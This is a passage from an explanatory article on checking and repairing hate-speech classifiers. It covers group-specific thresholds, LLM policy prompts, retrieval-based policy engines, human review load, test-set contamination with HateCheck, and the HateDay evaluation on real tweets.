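*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which describes methods developed at a large technology company, bases its approach to fairness on this rule. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the platform should remove posts with more than a 20 percent probability of breaking the rules. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 91 percent. The formula doesn't include the group, so the same threshold should apply to every group unless errors are worse for some groups than for others.

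The best reason to use separate thresholds for different slices is that a classifier's score is not always a reliable probability. Suppose 60 percent of all posts with a score of 0.7 are hateful, but only 30 percent of those that mention gay people are. A single cutoff of 0.7 then applies a stricter standard to posts that mention gay people. A higher cutoff for those posts would make the standard equal.

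Choosing thresholds to equalise error rates is harder to defend. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10 of a group's 100 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 10 percent. If the group also posts 900 birthday greetings, the rate drops to 1 percent, although the classifier has not improved on any difficult post. *Fairness On The Ground* adds that people could exploit a rule that equalises false negative rates by flooding the platform with obvious harassment, which the classifier would catch, lowering the measured rate for their group. To restore equality, the platform would have to become more lenient towards the group's other posts.

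Those examples concern the author's group. Thresholds based on target identity have a further problem, because a new post isn't labelled with the group it attacks. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, point out that a platform must first detect the target, and that one post can target several groups. If the detector recognises 80 percent of posts about a group, the new threshold can't help the other 20 percent.

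Gupta and colleagues also prove that, under realistic conditions, a classifier cannot have both equal accuracy and equal error rates across groups that differ in the prevalence of hateful text. For example, a classifier with 90 percent recall and 70 percent specificity for both groups is 80 percent accurate for a group where half the texts are hateful, but 72 percent accurate for one where a tenth are. A developer therefore has to choose which measure to equalize before adjusting the thresholds.

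### A clearer policy in the prompt

When the classifier is a language model, a developer can revise the written policy instead of the training data. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a system that researches a subject on the web and drafts moderation rules. The system's rules raised average F1 over five kinds of harmful content from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5 7B. The gains were clearest for violence, harassment and self-harm, where short definitions leave the most room for interpretation.

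A model can also fail to learn the distinction a policy describes. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slurs to the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. ShieldGemma, a safety model from Google, had the largest gain, from 0.45 to 0.64 in F1 for recognising reclaimed use. But its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it was flagging less of both. Calling every slur in that dataset reclaimed would give an F1 of about 0.74, so 0.64 is still poor.

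A long policy may work better if the model receives only the relevant parts. Willats and colleagues built such a system, the Contextual Policy Engine, at Contextual AI. It searches a written policy for passages relevant to a post and gives them to a language model, which returns a label and an explanation. The search makes each decision slower and more expensive, and any gap in the policy can cause an error.

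The engine's F1 on HateCheck was 0.988, compared with 0.996 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.887 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.851 for Perspective, all with hate-only settings. The engine's reported recall of 99.3 percent implies 17 misses, but the counts leave another 17 hateful cases unaccounted for. If those are also misses, recall is 98.7 percent. The company's own experts wrote the policy, and one of the paper's authors also co-wrote HateCheck, so the policy may suit this test unusually well.

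The team could easily change which groups the engine protects. They added Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people to the policy's list, and filled HateCheck's templates with these new targets. The engine's F1 on these cases was 0.972. They then removed one group at a time, which made attacks on that group acceptable under the policy. The engine correctly labelled 97 to 99 percent of the cases about the removed group.

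The edits affected other groups too. With all three groups on the list, the engine caught 94 percent of the hate against Trump voters. Removing homeless people from the list reduced that to 85 percent, although the policy on Trump voters had not changed. The edit worked almost perfectly on the cases about homeless people, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop.

Another option is to show the model earlier decisions on similar posts. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) compared giving models written rules with showing them the five most similar past cases. They tested two models that return choices or probabilities instead of free text. The past cases generally helped one model, Jev, separate harmful posts from harmless ones. With the other, Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without improving that separation.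 Comparing flagging rates, recall and specificity before and after a repair can reveal whether this has happened.

### Human review

A platform can send posts in the weak slice to human reviewers instead of relying on the classifier. This is easiest when a simple rule can identify those posts, such as checking for a commonly reclaimed slur. It is much harder for implicit hate, because a classifier that fails to detect it can't flag it for review.

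A more general way to choose posts for review is to use the model's confidence. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confidence could help with this in several settings, though its stated probabilities were not consistently accurate. Laya's confidence was less useful for finding errors. This kind of review misses errors that a model makes with high confidence.

The workload for moderators can be enormous. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewing the 1 percent of tweets that a good public model scores highest would catch only 20 to 40 percent of the hate in most languages and countries. Reviewing 10 percent would catch 70 to 90 percent in most of them but only 40 percent in Turkish. For English, 10 percent meant 5.1 million tweets a day. Moderators would also have to read a lot of abuse.

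### Public tests in training data

After a repair, the developer needs to test the classifier on data it has not trained on, which is difficult to guarantee with a public test suite. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collected 432 reports of evaluation data appearing in the training data of language models, of which 317 involved test sets. These general figures don't establish that any particular model trained on HateCheck.

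Edman and colleagues consider it highly likely that language models were trained on the texts of public hate speech datasets, but hard to determine whether they were also trained on the labels. Training on a sentence doesn't necessarily teach a model how the dataset labels it. HateCheck's public file lists each sentence with its label, so a model trained on the file could have learned both.

The evidence that OpenAI's service was trained on HateCheck is circumstantial. The service caught all 2,563 hateful cases when Willats and colleagues tested it, which fits the earlier suspicion that it had been trained on them. But its F1 was also 0.994 on new cases about homeless people, which were not in the public suite, so it can't have relied only on memorising complete sentences, though it may have learned the templates. Its lower scores for Trump voters (0.894) and furries (0.873) don't settle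 the question, because OpenAI's policy may not protect those groups.

New tests avoid some of this uncertainty. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used language models to write and validate cases for HateCheck's functionalities, and found the new cases more varied and natural than the template-based ones. A developer could create private cases the same way, but people should check that each case has the right label and belongs in its slice.

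### A representative day of tweets

Even an untouched test suite doesn't show how a classifier will perform on ordinary posts. To measure this, Tonneau and colleagues drew random samples from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets. On average, 0.7 percent were hateful, ranging from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India.

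The main metric was average precision. To calculate it, the analyst ranks all posts by score, notes the precision at the position of each hateful post, and averages those figures. If the two hateful posts in a set of ten rank first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second:

average precision = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

The drop from 87.2 percent on HateCheck to 9.4 percent on the random tweets is partly because hate is rare in real posts. When only 0.7 percent of posts are hateful, a classifier that catches 80 percent of them can wrongly flag no more than about one in 180 non-hateful posts if half of its flags are to be correct.

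Even the best model for each language or country never had both precision and recall above 50 percent. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The errors also show which slices matter on a real platform. Of the 50 tweets that the best model ranked highest in each sample, 32.3 percent were offensive but not hateful. Other high-ranking tweets quoted or reported someone else's hate, or were replies that might have been hateful in a context the annotators couldn't see.

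In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the models ranked too low. Academic datasets often neglect political hate, which made up 66 percent of all hate in the German sample, the highest share of any sample. Some of these misses may also come from differences in how hate is defined. "Greens are vermin" counts as hateful in HateDay but not under HateCheck's definition, which doesn't protect political affiliation, so a model trained on a similar definition would be correct not to flag it.

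Average precision was higher where the targets covered by academic datasets resembled the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76), but it was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. This suggests that developers should collect examples of neglected targets before adding more of the usual ones. But the correlation rests on only 12 samples, and prevalence, the share of tweets that are hateful, may account for part of it. India's datasets matched the real targets well and India had the highest average precision, 42.9 percent, but it also had the highest prevalence. A classifier with a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent would have a precision of 41 percent at India's prevalence and 17 percent at the US prevalence of 0.5 percent.

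The samples are too small for a detailed slice analysis. The number of hateful tweets ranges from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India, so most target groups have only a few each.

### Checking the repair

Before repairing the classifier, the developer divides the cases in each slice into one part for training, one for choosing between repairs, and one kept untouched for the final check. All versions of a template belong in the same part, as do posts from the same thread. The final part should include some kinds of expression that appear in neither of the others. Repeatedly testing on it and adjusting the classifier would in effect make it training data, so the developer should use it once and then replace it.

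The developer then compares the old and new classifiers on every slice, at the thresholds the platform will use, and reads the texts that the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong. To estimate the effect on the platform, the developer has to weight each slice's error rate by how often such posts occur there. The next table uses invented figures for a repair meant to stop false flags on counter-speech, based on 100,000 posts, of which 700 are hateful.

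| Non-hateful slice | Posts | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | False flags before | False flags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech | 300 | 80% | 30% | 240 | 90 |
| Offensive but not hateful | 5,000 | 10% | 12% | 500 | 600 |
| Other posts | 94,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 470 | 564 |
| Total | 99,300 | | | 1,210 | 1,254 |

The total number of false flags rises by 44, even though the simple average of the three rates falls from 30 to 14 percent, because small increases on common posts outweigh a large improvement on rare ones. The platform may still prefer the new classifier because it wrongly flags much less counter-speech. It should weigh that improvement against the extra false flags, and set a maximum error rate for important rare slices so that a low total doesn't hide a high error rate in one of them.

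The frequencies have to come from a random sample of the platform's posts, not from HateCheck or COLD. If 60 of 20,000 sampled posts are counter-speech, the estimated share is 0.3 percent, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.39 percent. Counting views instead of posts would better estimate how many people see the missed hate, but Tonneau and colleagues had no data on views, and outside auditors will often lack them too.
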